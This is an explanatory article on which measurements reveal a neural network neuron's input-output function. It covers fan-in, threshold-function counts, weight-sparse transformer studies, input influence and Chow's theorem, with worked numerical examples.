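# What Neuron-Level Measurements Reveal About a Neuron's Input-Output Function

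## What a neuron computes and what can be measured

An artificial neural network consists of layers of small computing units, called neurons, that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the constants inside the neurons until the network is good at a task such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody assigns each neuron its role, so researchers have to take measurements after training to find out what it is. Many measurements are available, but some only reflect how the network was wired or duplicate other measurements, rather than revealing what the neuron has learned.

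### The ordinary neuron

Write x₁, x₂, … xₙ for a neuron's inputs. The neuron computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

a = f(z)

The weights w₁ to wₙ multiply the inputs, one weight for each input, and the bias b is a constant that shifts the total. The total z is the pre-activation, the output a is the activation, and f is a nonlinear function. The designer chooses f before training, which then sets the weights and the bias. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This bend at zero makes ReLU nonlinear. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can.

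Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through an example of a neuron with three inputs and no bias. Its weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and its inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying each weight by its input gives 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, which add up to 0.666. ReLU doesn't change positive values, so the activation is also 0.666. About nine tenths of it comes from the third input.

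Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. On the same three inputs, its pre-activation is −3.018, so its activation is 0. Activations alone cannot distinguish this neuron from one whose pre-activation was −0.001 and would have become positive with a slight increase. The bias matters just as much as the weights. With a bias of −0.7 and the same weights, the first neuron would have a pre-activation of −0.034 on these inputs, and its activation would also be 0.

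Researchers use the word "neuron" in slightly different ways. In convolutional image networks, most use it for a whole filter, which slides across the image and produces a map with one value per position. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses it for each output of a weighted sum plus a constant, which is the pre-activation in the equations above.

### Neurons in a transformer

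In transformers, the design behind today's language models, each neuron has a second set of weights. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Every layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get a score for each possible next token (a word or part of one).

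Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in this setting as reading from the stream and writing to it. Both words are shorthand for simple arithmetic. Reading means taking the dot product of the stream, after a normalisation step, with the neuron's reading weights, a vector w_in of the same length as the stream. The result is large and positive when the stream points strongly in roughly that direction. Writing means adding a multiple of another vector, the output weights w_out, back to the stream. For an ordinary neuron, leaving out the bias and writing x for the normalised stream, the two steps are

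a = f(w_in · x)

new stream = old stream + a · w_out

So everything the neuron passes from its reading side to its writing side has to fit into the one number a.

Many recent models use gated neurons instead, which have two reading vectors. Gerstner and Schütze name OLMo and Llama among the models with the variant called SwiGLU, and Gemma as one with the close relative GeGLU. A SwiGLU neuron computes

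a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

and then adds a · w_out to the stream as before. The function Swish, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) writes it out, is g·σ(g), where σ is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−g)) that climbs from 0 to 1. For large positive g it is close to g itself, and for very negative g it is close to zero. A few values show how the two readings combine:

| w_gate · x | Swish of it | w_in · x | activation a |
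|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 1.76 | −1.5 | −2.64 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 1.5 | −0.40 |
| −5 | −0.03 | 1.5 | −0.05 |

In the first two rows, the gate is open and the sign of the second reading determines whether the neuron adds w_out to the stream or subtracts it, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add. In the third row, the gate is weakly negative, so Swish is also weakly negative and reverses the sign of the activation. This case is easy to overlook because researchers often treat Swish as a smoothed ReLU, but Gerstner and Schütze found neurons in which the reversal clearly made a difference.

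They also point out that flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out in a gated neuron reverses the sign of every activation but doesn't change what the neuron adds to the network. Similarly, doubling w_in and halving w_out doubles every activation without changing what the network computes. We therefore can't learn much from the sign or size of a gated neuron's activation without also looking at w_out.

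### Two meanings of "function"

A neuron's "function" can mean its input-output function, which is the rule by which its inputs determine its output, or its role, which is what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole trained network.

Knowing the weights, the bias and f is enough to answer the first question completely. For the three-input neuron above, the rule is ReLU(0.34x₁ − 0.02x₂ + 1.01x₃), which gives the output for every possible input. With thousands of inputs, the rule is still fully known, but it is too large for a person to take in.

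A neuron's role in the network can't be determined from its weights alone. For example, a ReLU neuron with two inputs that are always 0 or 1, both weights equal to 1, and a bias of −1.5 outputs 0.5 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so its rule detects a conjunction. But if the two inputs always switch on together in the data the network receives, the neuron only passes along information that either input already carried. Its weights are the same whether or not the inputs are linked in this way. We also can't tell from the weights what the two inputs represent or whether any later layer uses the neuron's output.

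A neuron's role follows from the weights of the entire network together with the data. Researchers cannot infer it from the neuron's own weights alone, so they also measure other things.

### Weights, activations and interventions

The measurements draw on three sources. The first is the weights. They are exact, and inspecting them takes little compute because no data has to run through the network, but they may not show which combinations of inputs actually occur.

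The second source is activations on data. Researchers can search for the input that activates a neuron most strongly, as Dumitru Erhan proposed in 2009, or run a large set of examples through the network and look at those with the highest activations. Feucht and Bau describe a refinement for image networks. Researchers mark the image regions where a filter's values fall in its top 1% and compare them with regions that a separate model has labelled as plane, head, fur and so on. A close match suggests that the filter detects that kind of object. Such a record can miss whether the rest of the network uses the signal. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network need not use a feature (a property of the input that it represents) just because people can describe that feature well in words.

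Interventions, the third source, directly test how the network uses a neuron. The most common is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a neuron's activation with zero or some other fixed value and observes what changes. In the scene classifier that Feucht and Bau discuss, removing a single unit that matched "snow" reduced accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9–10%. An ablation may not show what the neuron was responding to, and it can make a neuron look unused when others carry the same information.

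The result also depends on context. In an image generator that had learned to draw churches, raising the activations of "door" units at a chosen spot added doors only where a door would make sense, and not in the sky, for example. A single effect size for those units would average over these different cases.

### Polysemantic neurons

Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes all of this harder. These neurons are called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to one recognisable thing is called monosemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a polysemantic neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most neurons in modern transformers are polysemantic, and that monosemantic ones occur in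 the same layers. Feucht and Bau cite a search through language models by Wes Gurnee and co-workers that found single monosemantic neurons in middle layers that tracked whether a text was Python code, and polysemantic neurons in early layers that activated for an assortment of rare word sequences.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* argues that when features outnumber neurons, some neurons must represent several features. A trained network can tolerate this sharing when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input, because features that share a neuron then rarely occur together.

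A polysemantic neuron is not necessarily evidence of superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns against that inference, and Shi and colleagues explain that a neuron can also be polysemantic because features do not line up one by one with neurons. Suppose one feature adds (0.71, 0.71) to the activations of two neurons, and a second feature adds (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds to both features. But the two directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere with each other, and each can be recovered without error from the sum or difference of the two activations.

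Whether a neuron's concepts are "apparently unrelated" also depends on how we classify its inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) studies neurons that fire for every sense of an ambiguous word, as a neuron might for "bank" whether the text is about rivers or money. Such a neuron handles several concepts if we classify its inputs by meaning, but only one if we classify them by word form. The paper argues that word form is the better description, partly because ablating these neurons had minimal effect on how the model processed the senses. The activations alone suggested a mixture of concepts, and correcting that impression required an intervention, among other tests.

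The two meanings of "function" differ more for a polysemantic neuron, which has exactly one input-output function but may have several roles. Any statistic averaged over all the data will blend those roles.

### Three requirements for a useful measurement

Joshua Clancy proposed a rule for choosing among the many possible measurements in *What's in the box?!*, an essay that had appeared by May 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Clancy requires a measurement to give information about the mapping from input to output, relate to what the network learned, and add something that the other measurements do not already imply.

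The essay is purely theoretical and presents no data. Clancy calls it a personal project and expects that carrying out its proposals would require software nobody has built. It also suggests three measurements: which inputs are active together, how strongly each one affects the output, and how often the neuron fires compared with its inputs. These are untested conjectures. The requirements are more secure because readers can judge them by argument.

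Clancy requires a measurement to give information about the mapping because training rewards a network for turning inputs into good outputs. Whatever a neuron has specialised in must therefore show up in how it connects the two. A histogram of a neuron's activations describes only its outputs, and two neurons with quite different weights can produce the same histogram. Clancy does not limit the mapping to the neuron's immediate inputs, though. In Clancy's account, a neuron is valuable if it helps both to recognise some condition in the network's input and to bring about a suitable change in the network's output. On that reading, a measurement that links photographs to activations meets the requirement, and so does one that links activations to the final answer.

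Requiring a measurement to relate to learning helps avoid mistaking what the designer chose for what the network learned. The essay gives the number of inputs as an example of a quantity that fails this requirement. A practical check is to repeat the measurement on a copy of the network with random weights. If the result hardly changes, it reflects the architecture. Shi and colleagues show the need for such controls in sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to break a layer's activations into a few interpretable directions. Versions whose directions could barely move from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score on those evaluations was weak evidence that an autoencoder had learned meaningful directions.

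Clancy sets two preconditions for this. The network must have trained for long enough that its connections are worth measuring, and researchers should preferably prune the connections that contribute nothing. The first is hard to dispute. The second is more limiting because pruning changes the network, so a finding about the pruned network applies to the original only if the two still work the same way internally.

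The requirement that a measurement add new information needs the most careful wording, because some repetition is hard to notice. If a neuron is active on 3% of examples, reporting that it is silent on 97% obviously adds nothing. It is less obvious that a neuron's firing frequency and the input frequency on the channel it feeds are the same quantity, as the essay notes.

But the requirement makes sense only relative to the few summaries a researcher has already reported. A candidate meets it if someone who knew only those numbers about the neuron could not have worked out the new one. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out nearly everything, because the full set of weights determines every statistic one could compute from weights, and the weights and data together determine every activation and the result of every ablation.

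## Why counting a neuron's inputs says little

A neuron's fan-in is the number of connections coming into it, which is easy to look up. Clancy uses this kind of count as an example of a measurement that helps little, because it describes only the inputs and leaves out how they relate to the output. A neuron that combines a thousand signals could do something more complicated than one that combines three, but even neurons with the same fan-in can behave differently. Of two neurons with three inputs each, one may fire only when all three are on, while the other may fire when any of them is on.

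Strictly, Clancy's example is a group of inputs within a neuron that can activate it without the others. Counting the inputs in such a group at least requires using data to find the group. Fan-in, the total number of inputs to a neuron, is even less informative because training doesn't change it in most networks.

### Fan-in in a dense layer

Most networks use dense layers, in which every neuron has a connection to every number the layer receives. The designer therefore sets the fan-in of every neuron in a layer by choosing how many numbers the layer receives. In GPT-2 medium, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the residual stream holds 1,024 numbers, and each of the 4,096 neurons in each of the 24 layers receives all of them. All 98,304 neurons have a fan-in of 1,024, both before and after training.

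Counting the earlier neurons that can reach a given neuron through the residual stream doesn't help either, because the count depends only on the neuron's layer. For example, every neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium can receive input from all 94,208 neurons in the 23 layers before it.

The strengths of these indirect connections do depend on training. Each strength, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's reading weights. Counting only the large virtual weights would still include connections that do no useful work. According to an article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, large virtual weights can join two components that never interact on real data. Researchers suspect that these "interference weights" arise from superposition. Some would be irrelevant to the model's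 behaviour and others harmful to it.

### How many functions share the same count

We can quantify how much fan-in leaves undetermined about a neuron's function by simplifying the neuron. A threshold neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum plus bias is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Suppose its inputs are also always 0 or 1.

Two binary inputs have four combinations. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 16 functions. A threshold neuron can compute 14 of these. The two exceptions are "exactly one input is on" and its opposite. To compute "exactly one input is on", the neuron would need w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be above zero, but b and w₁ + w₂ + b to be zero or below. Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, a contradiction. The opposite function fails for a similar reason.

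With three inputs, the neuron can compute 104 of the 256 Boolean functions. Changing only the bias can switch it between three of them. If all three weights are 1, a bias of −2.5 makes the neuron fire only when every input is on, a bias of −1.5 when at least two are on, and a bias of −0.5 when at least one is on.

Not all of the 104 functions depend on all three inputs. *Enumerating Hassett's wall and chamber decomposition of the moduli space* (2017), a mathematics paper that also deals with threshold functions, sorts them by how many inputs they really depend on. Sorting the three-input functions this way also shows where the total comes from:

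- 72 depend on all three inputs. There are nine basic patterns: "all on", "at least one on", "at least two on", three of the form "this one and at least one of the others", and three of the form "this one or both of the others". Each has eight versions, because any of the three inputs can count as off instead of on.
- 24 depend on exactly two inputs, with eight functions for each of the three pairs.
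- 6 depend on a single input, which the neuron either copies or inverts.
- 2 are constant and ignore every input.

In nearly a third of the functions a three-input neuron can compute, at least one input has no effect on the output. So a neuron's fan-in is only an upper limit on the number of inputs that affect its output.

The totals grow quickly, as enumeration for four and five inputs shows:

| Inputs | All functions | Threshold functions | Bits |
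|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 16.5 |

The last column is the base-two logarithm of the number of threshold functions. *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026) gives this logarithm as the neuron's capacity. It is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers we would need to identify the function once we know the fan-in.

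Nobody has an exact formula for the number of threshold functions with n inputs, but *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015) uses a theorem by Chow to show how fast it can grow. The theorem uses n + 1 counts for each threshold function. The first is the number of input combinations that make the output 1, and the others are the number of those combinations that have each input on. Chow proved that no two threshold functions share the same list of counts. Each count lies between 0 and 2ⁿ, so there can be at most (2ⁿ + 1)ⁿ⁺¹ threshold functions. The base-2 logarithm of this limit is about n(n + 1), or roughly the square of the fan-in.

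The true number of threshold functions also grows at about this rate. According to *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions* (2020), it approaches twice the number of ways to choose n items from 2ⁿ − 1 as n becomes large. For 1,024 inputs, identifying one function among that many takes about 1.04 million bits. If GPT-2 medium's neurons were threshold neurons with binary inputs, we would still need about a million yes-or-no answers to identify a neuron's function after learning its fan-in.

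Real neurons take continuous inputs, so they can compute infinitely many functions. But capacity includes every function a neuron could compute with some choice of weights, and training may reach only a small part of that range. The figure measures how little the number of inputs rules out, not how varied trained neurons are.

### When training influences the count

Fan-in becomes more interesting if some weights are exactly zero, because a zero weight is the same as no connection. Pruning leaves neurons in the same layer with different numbers of inputs, so the architecture alone no longer determines the count.

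Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) went further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and trained transformers under this restriction, so that neurons would have few enough connections for a person to trace. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They began with a dense network and tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

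Even here, the researchers determined much of the count themselves. They kept the same fraction of weights in every matrix, which fixed the average number of inputs per neuron in advance. If the residual stream has 2,048 entries, as in most of their experiments, and one weight in 100 is kept, the average neuron has about 20 inputs regardless of the training data. Training determines only which neurons get more than the average and which inputs they keep.

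Gao and colleagues also required every neuron to keep at least four nonzero weights, to avoid "dead" neurons that never activate. They later doubted this rule because it made the model's predictions slightly worse and, they suspect, keeps irrelevant neurons alive. If a neuron has exactly four connections, they may therefore result from the rule rather than from anything the neuron learned.

Selecting weights by size also calls for caution, because it can keep a large weight on an input that is nearly always zero and remove a smaller weight on an often active input, even though the smaller weight may have affected the neuron's output more.

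Sparse models gave the researchers much simpler circuits. A circuit here is a set of neurons and other components, with the connections between them, that can perform a task on its own. The researchers built 20 small Python tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many components as possible while keeping the model's error at a set level, replacing each removed component's activation with its average over the training data. The circuits from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models of similar ability.

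The circuit for closing quotation marks uses two neurons. One responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Two channels of an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) then carry the result to the end of the string. These neurons and channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine of them, but the total doesn't show which nine. The other 32 may matter for other tasks.

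The count was still a useful guide to how hard a circuit would be to understand. Gao and colleagues expected components with fewer connections to be easier to trace, and they were optimistic that someone could understand the circuit with 41 connections without looking at task data. A circuit for counting nested brackets had 283 connections in its six main channels and another 1,217 in components they left out of their description. They thought this circuit would be difficult to trace without task data.

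In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that these circuits do not match what the model computes. A circuit can perform a task on its own even if the full model doesn't rely on it. If Drori is right, the model itself may not use those nine connections to close strings.

### Testing one weight at a time

A more direct approach is to remove a single connection and see what changes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this for weights in four models. The two sparse models are Gao and colleagues' Python model, in which about 99% of the weights are zero, and Drori's model trained on simple stories, in which about 98% are zero. The two dense models are Pythia-70m, a small general language model, and a counterpart of Drori's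 model with the same architecture.

For each weight, they ran the model over a body of text twice, once unchanged and once with the weight set to zero, and compared the next-token predictions to find the positions where the weight mattered most. They gave a large language model the text at those positions, with up to eight tokens of context on either side, and had it write short Python functions that describe where the weight matters. For example, a function might return "true" whenever the current token is "import" or "from". They generated 100 candidates for each weight and kept the best.

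To score a candidate, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the function returned "true". Write L₀ for the original model's loss (its average prediction error), L for the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f for the loss after restoring the weight at the chosen positions. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L − L₀)

The inverse score uses the same formula, but with the weight restored only where the function returned "false". A good description has high recovery and a low inverse score.

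Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350. Restoring the weight at the chosen positions lowers the loss to 2.341, so the recovery is 1 − 0.001/0.010, or 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.349, so the inverse score is 0.1. The overall score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse score. Both are 0.9 here, so the score is 0.9.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim called a weight interpretable if its score was at least 0.75 and the function returned "true" at no more than half of all positions. Without the second condition, a function that always returned "true" would have perfect recovery while describing nothing. A function that picked half the positions at random would score only about 0.5.

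A description can also fit chance features of the text the language model used to write it, so the researchers tested each description on new text, first on one sample and then on ten more. The strictest rate counts a weight only if its average over the ten samples reliably passes. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed each test.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
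|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training text. On the strictest test, the sparse model's rate is about six times the dense model's. The absolute percentages are less reliable, because they moved by up to 30 percentage points when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim changed the language model that wrote the descriptions, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

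Two abstracts give other percentages for the same work. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a workshop abstract, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the test on one new sample. The full paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, but the paper never defines that range, and the range matches none of the columns above. The closest statement in the text is that up to 20–30% of the weights with a large effect have a description that works, so the range may refer only to those weights. The 15% and 9.6% are safer to quote because the paper explains exactly what they measure.

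A weight that fails the test may still be meaningful, because the descriptions can refer only to nearby tokens and so can't capture something like "this passage is about a person". One weight in the circuit for closing strings scored −0.98 when descriptions could refer only to the current token and 0.83 when they could also refer to the previous eight. When a weight passes, its description explains when the weight matters but not what it does.

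### A neuron with 86 inputs

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also examined individual neurons. One neuron in the sparse story model shows what an input count leaves out, even when most weights are zero. It has 86 nonzero input weights. Judging by its activations, it detects verbs of speech, with high values on words like "announced" and "whispered" and strongly negative values before the nonlinearity on "is" and "are".

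The researchers ranked the 86 weights by the largest change each caused in the model's predictions and studied the top 20. The other 66 had effects too small to distinguish from measurement noise on the text they used. The 20 fell into five groups:

- six push the neuron up on verbs of speech,
- three push it down on verbs of thought such as "believed",
- one pushes it down on "would" and "could",
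- seven respond to commas and full stops at the ends of clauses,
- three respond to more specific words or patterns.

Some of the 20 weights had a recovery below the 0.75 threshold, so the grouping depends partly on the researchers' judgment. The weight for "would" and "could", for instance, had a recovery of only 0.27.

We could not have learned any of this from the numbers 86 or 20. A neuron in the Python model has only nine nonzero input weights, but they also do several jobs, including separate ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The two neurons differ much less in what they do than 9 and 86 suggest.

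However, we shouldn't treat the 66 weak weights as absent. The test removed one weight at a time, and many small contributions could add up to a noticeable effect. Checking this would require removing all 66 together.

Effects varied just as widely across the sparse models as a whole. Removing a single weight changed the loss by anywhere from less than 0.000001 to more than 0.001, a range of about four orders of magnitude, but a count gives all these weights the same value.

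### Whether more connections mean more importance

In a sparsely trained network, a neuron's input count may plausibly be informative. Neurons share a limited number of nonzero weights, so one that keeps 86 has more of the matrix's largest weights than one that keeps nine. If training gives those weights to neurons that reduce the loss, a high count should indicate importance.

Results from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give this some support. Their sparse models had a substantial group of weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001. The dense model from Drori had hardly any such weights, and the sample from Pythia-70m had none, as we would expect if sparse networks concentrate their computation in fewer connections. A surviving connection in a sparse network is therefore better evidence that the network uses the input than a nonzero weight in a dense network, where nearly every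 weight is nonzero.

That is a reason to count connections, but it doesn't show that a neuron with more connections matters more than its neighbour. Researchers would need to compare each neuron's count with the damage from removing that neuron, and the evidence here is indirect. Some of it suggests otherwise. When Gao and colleagues made their models larger but kept the total number of nonzero weights the same, each neuron had fewer connections on average, yet the models made better predictions and had smaller circuits. In the neuron with 86 inputs, about three quarters of the connections had no measurable effect individually.

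In a sparse network, fan-in is worth recording because it limits how many inputs can directly affect a neuron. It may also help in choosing which neurons to look at first, but it is a poor basis for ranking them.

### An effective number of inputs

A better count would give strong inputs more weight than negligible ones. Write c₁ to cₙ for the sizes of the inputs' contributions, ignoring their signs. The effective number of inputs is

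N = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)² / (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)

If k inputs contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, N is k. If the contributions are unequal, N is smaller than the number of inputs that contribute. Economists use the same formula to calculate how many equal-sized firms would make a market as concentrated as the real one.

The three-input neuron from Feucht and Bau had contributions of 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606. Their absolute values add up to 0.682, whose square is 0.465. The sum of their squares is 0.372, so N is 0.465/0.372, or 1.25. On this example, the neuron behaves almost as if it had only one input.

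Suppose a neuron has 86 inputs, with 20 contributions of size 1 and 66 of size 0.01. The effective number of inputs is then 21.3. If one of the 20 larger contributions grows to size 10, the effective number drops to 7.4, even though the neuron still has 86 inputs.

These figures depend on how we define an input's contribution. On a single example, the obvious choice is the absolute value of the product of the weight and the input. Over a whole dataset, the standard deviation of that product is better, because an input that never changes only shifts the total, as the bias does. For example, an input that is always 5, with a weight of 2, always adds 10, which doesn't help the neuron distinguish examples. We could also use the change in loss from removing each weight, which would account for the rest of the network but require many more runs.

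The effective number improves on fan-in because it depends on the learned weights and, if we define contributions using the input values, on the data. But it doesn't identify the strong inputs or distinguish those that raise the total from those that lower it. It also counts two inputs separately even if they always carry the same signal. If a neuron uses three inputs on computer code and three others on ordinary prose, all equally strong, the effective number over both kinds of text can be six even though the neuron never uses more than three at once.

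In a transformer, it is also unclear what counts as one input. A single feature can be spread over the entire residual stream, so a neuron that detects only this feature could have 1,024 equally large contributions and an effective number of 1,024.

The formula also covers only the weighted sum, not the bias or the activation function. The three neurons with weights of 1 and different biases all have an effective number of 3 when every input is equally active, but one fires only when all three inputs are active, one needs two, and one needs only one. If a ReLU neuron's total is −3, an input that adds 2 leaves the output at zero, however large its share of the contributions.

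## How much each input can change the output

One of the three measurements Clancy proposed is how strongly each input affects the output, which a count of inputs leaves out. An input with a larger weight adds more to the sum, but whether that changes the output also depends on the other weights and the threshold.

### Influence

Take a threshold neuron again, but let its inputs and output be −1 instead of 0 when they are off, and write the bias b as a threshold θ = −b, so that the neuron fires when its weighted sum is above θ. Keller and Klein (2019), in *Biased Halfspaces, Noise Sensitivity, and Local Chernoff Inequalities*, give an example with weights of 4/5 and 3/5 and a threshold of 0:

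| x₁ | x₂ | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.4 | −1 |

The output always equals x₁. Flipping x₂ changes the sum by 1.2 but never changes its sign, so x₂ has no effect on the output, even though its weight is three quarters that of x₁.

The influence of an input is the probability that flipping it changes the output, when every combination of inputs is equally likely:

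Infᵢ = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with xᵢ flipped)]

In the example, x₁ has an influence of 1 and x₂ has an influence of 0.

The idea of influence comes from the study of voting. O'Donnell's (2021) textbook on Boolean functions traces it to the geneticist Penrose, who introduced it in 1946. The lawyer Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965 and sued the board of Nassau County, New York, after proving that its voting system gave some towns zero influence. Penrose also found that in a simple majority vote among n voters, each has an influence of about 0.8/√n. In a neuron with 1,025 equal weights and a threshold of 0, flipping one input therefore changes the output about 2.5% of the time.

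Weights still give some information about influence. O'Donnell and Servedio point out in *The Chow Parameters Problem* that if one input of a threshold neuron has more influence than another, its weight is also larger, ignoring signs. But an input with a larger weight doesn't always have more influence. A neuron with weights of 3, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 0 fires exactly when at least two inputs are on, so all three inputs have the same influence. Keller and Klein proved that the largest weight, together with how often the neuron fires, determines the largest influence up to a constant factor, but this result doesn't determine the other influences.

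Influence depends only on whether the neuron fires, so it doesn't capture changes in how strongly it fires. If the neuron in the table were a ReLU neuron, turning x₂ on while x₁ is on would raise its activation from 0.2 to 1.4, which could greatly affect later layers.

### Chow's theorem

Influences have no sign and don't tell us how often a neuron fires. In 1961, Chow proved that a closely related set of numbers describes a threshold neuron completely. Write E for the average over all combinations of inputs. The numbers are

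- the mean output, m = E[f(x)],
- one correlation for each input, cᵢ = E[f(x)·xᵢ].

"Correlation" here means the average product of input and output, without the usual rescaling. The mean and the n correlations contain the same information as Chow's counts in the discussion of fan-in. By the full theorem, if f is a threshold function, no other Boolean function has the same mean and correlations, even one that a threshold neuron can't compute.

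De, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2012), in *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem*, give a short proof. Let f fire when w·x − θ is above zero, and nudge θ slightly if necessary so that w·x − θ is never exactly zero. Suppose another function g has the same mean and correlations. Then

E[(f − g)(w·x − θ)] = w₁(E[f·x₁] − E[g·x₁]) + … + wₙ(E[f·xₙ] − E[g·xₙ]) − θ(E[f] − E[g]) = 0

because every bracket on the right is zero.

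For any single combination of inputs, the product (f − g)(w·x − θ) is zero if f and g agree. If they differ, the product is positive, because both factors are positive when f is 1 and g is −1, and both are negative when f is −1 and g is 1. Since the product is never negative, its average can be zero only if it is zero for every combination of inputs. So f and g agree everywhere.

The proof fails if f is not a threshold function, because the sign of f then need not match the sign of a weighted sum.

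Describing a neuron by its mean and n correlations takes n + 1 numbers, as many as its n weights and bias, but it removes an ambiguity. With a threshold of 0, weights of 3, 2 and 2 give the same function as weights of 1, 1 and 1, and therefore the same mean and correlations.

### Three neurons with equal weights

The three neurons from the discussion of fan-in all have weights of 1, and their thresholds become 2, 0 and −2 when each input is either 1 or −1. The weighted sum is 3 for one of the eight input combinations, 1 for three, −1 for three and −3 for one. The neuron with threshold 2 (AND) therefore fires on one combination, the neuron with threshold 0 (majority) on four, and the neuron with threshold −2 (OR) on seven.

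For AND, the mean output is (1 − 7)/8 = −3/4. Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden (2018) explain in *Public Projects, Boolean Functions, and the Borders of Border's Theorem* that an input's correlation with the output is half the difference between the mean output with that input on and the mean output with it off. With outputs of 1 and −1, this equals the difference between the two firing probabilities. AND fires on one of the four combinations with the input on and on none with it off, so the correlation is 1/4.

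| Neuron | θ | Mean | Each correlation | Fires if input on | Fires if input off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 2 | −3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| OR | −2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/4 |

The weights don't distinguish the AND, OR and majority neurons from one another. The correlations distinguish the majority neuron from the other two, but they don't distinguish AND from OR. The mean output distinguishes all three.

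The mean alone isn't enough to identify a function. Of the 256 Boolean functions of three inputs, 70 have a mean of 0, including majority and the function that copies x₁. These two differ in their correlations with the inputs, which are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2 for majority and 1, 0 and 0 for the copying function.

Adding influences to this table would give no new information, because they match the correlations. Flipping an input changes AND only when the other two inputs are on, which has a probability of 1/4. It changes majority when the other two differ (1/2) and OR when both are off (1/4). *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) gives the general rule that, for any threshold function, an input's influence is the absolute value of its correlation, so a threshold neuron's correlations also give its influences.

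### Required, sufficient, substitutable and inhibitory inputs

The last two columns of the table also show each input's role in the neuron's rule. An input is required if the neuron never fires without it, as in AND, and sufficient if the neuron always fires when that input is on, as in OR. In majority, no input is required or sufficient. We can compute both columns from the mean m and the correlations cᵢ, because the firing probability is (1 + m + cᵢ)/2 with input i on and (1 + m − cᵢ)/2 with it off.

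An inhibitory input has a negative correlation. If the weights are changed to 1, 1 and −1 and the threshold stays at 2, the neuron fires only when x₁ and x₂ are on and x₃ is off. The correlation of x₃ is −1/4, and x₃ has a veto because the neuron never fires when it is on. With the threshold at 1, x₃ has no veto, but turning it on lowers the firing probability from 3/4 to 1/4. Influence doesn't distinguish excitation from inhibition because it drops the sign.

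Whether two inputs can substitute for each other is a question about pairs. Here is the firing probability for different settings of two inputs, averaged over the remaining one:

| Neuron | Neither on | One on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Majority | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| OR | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

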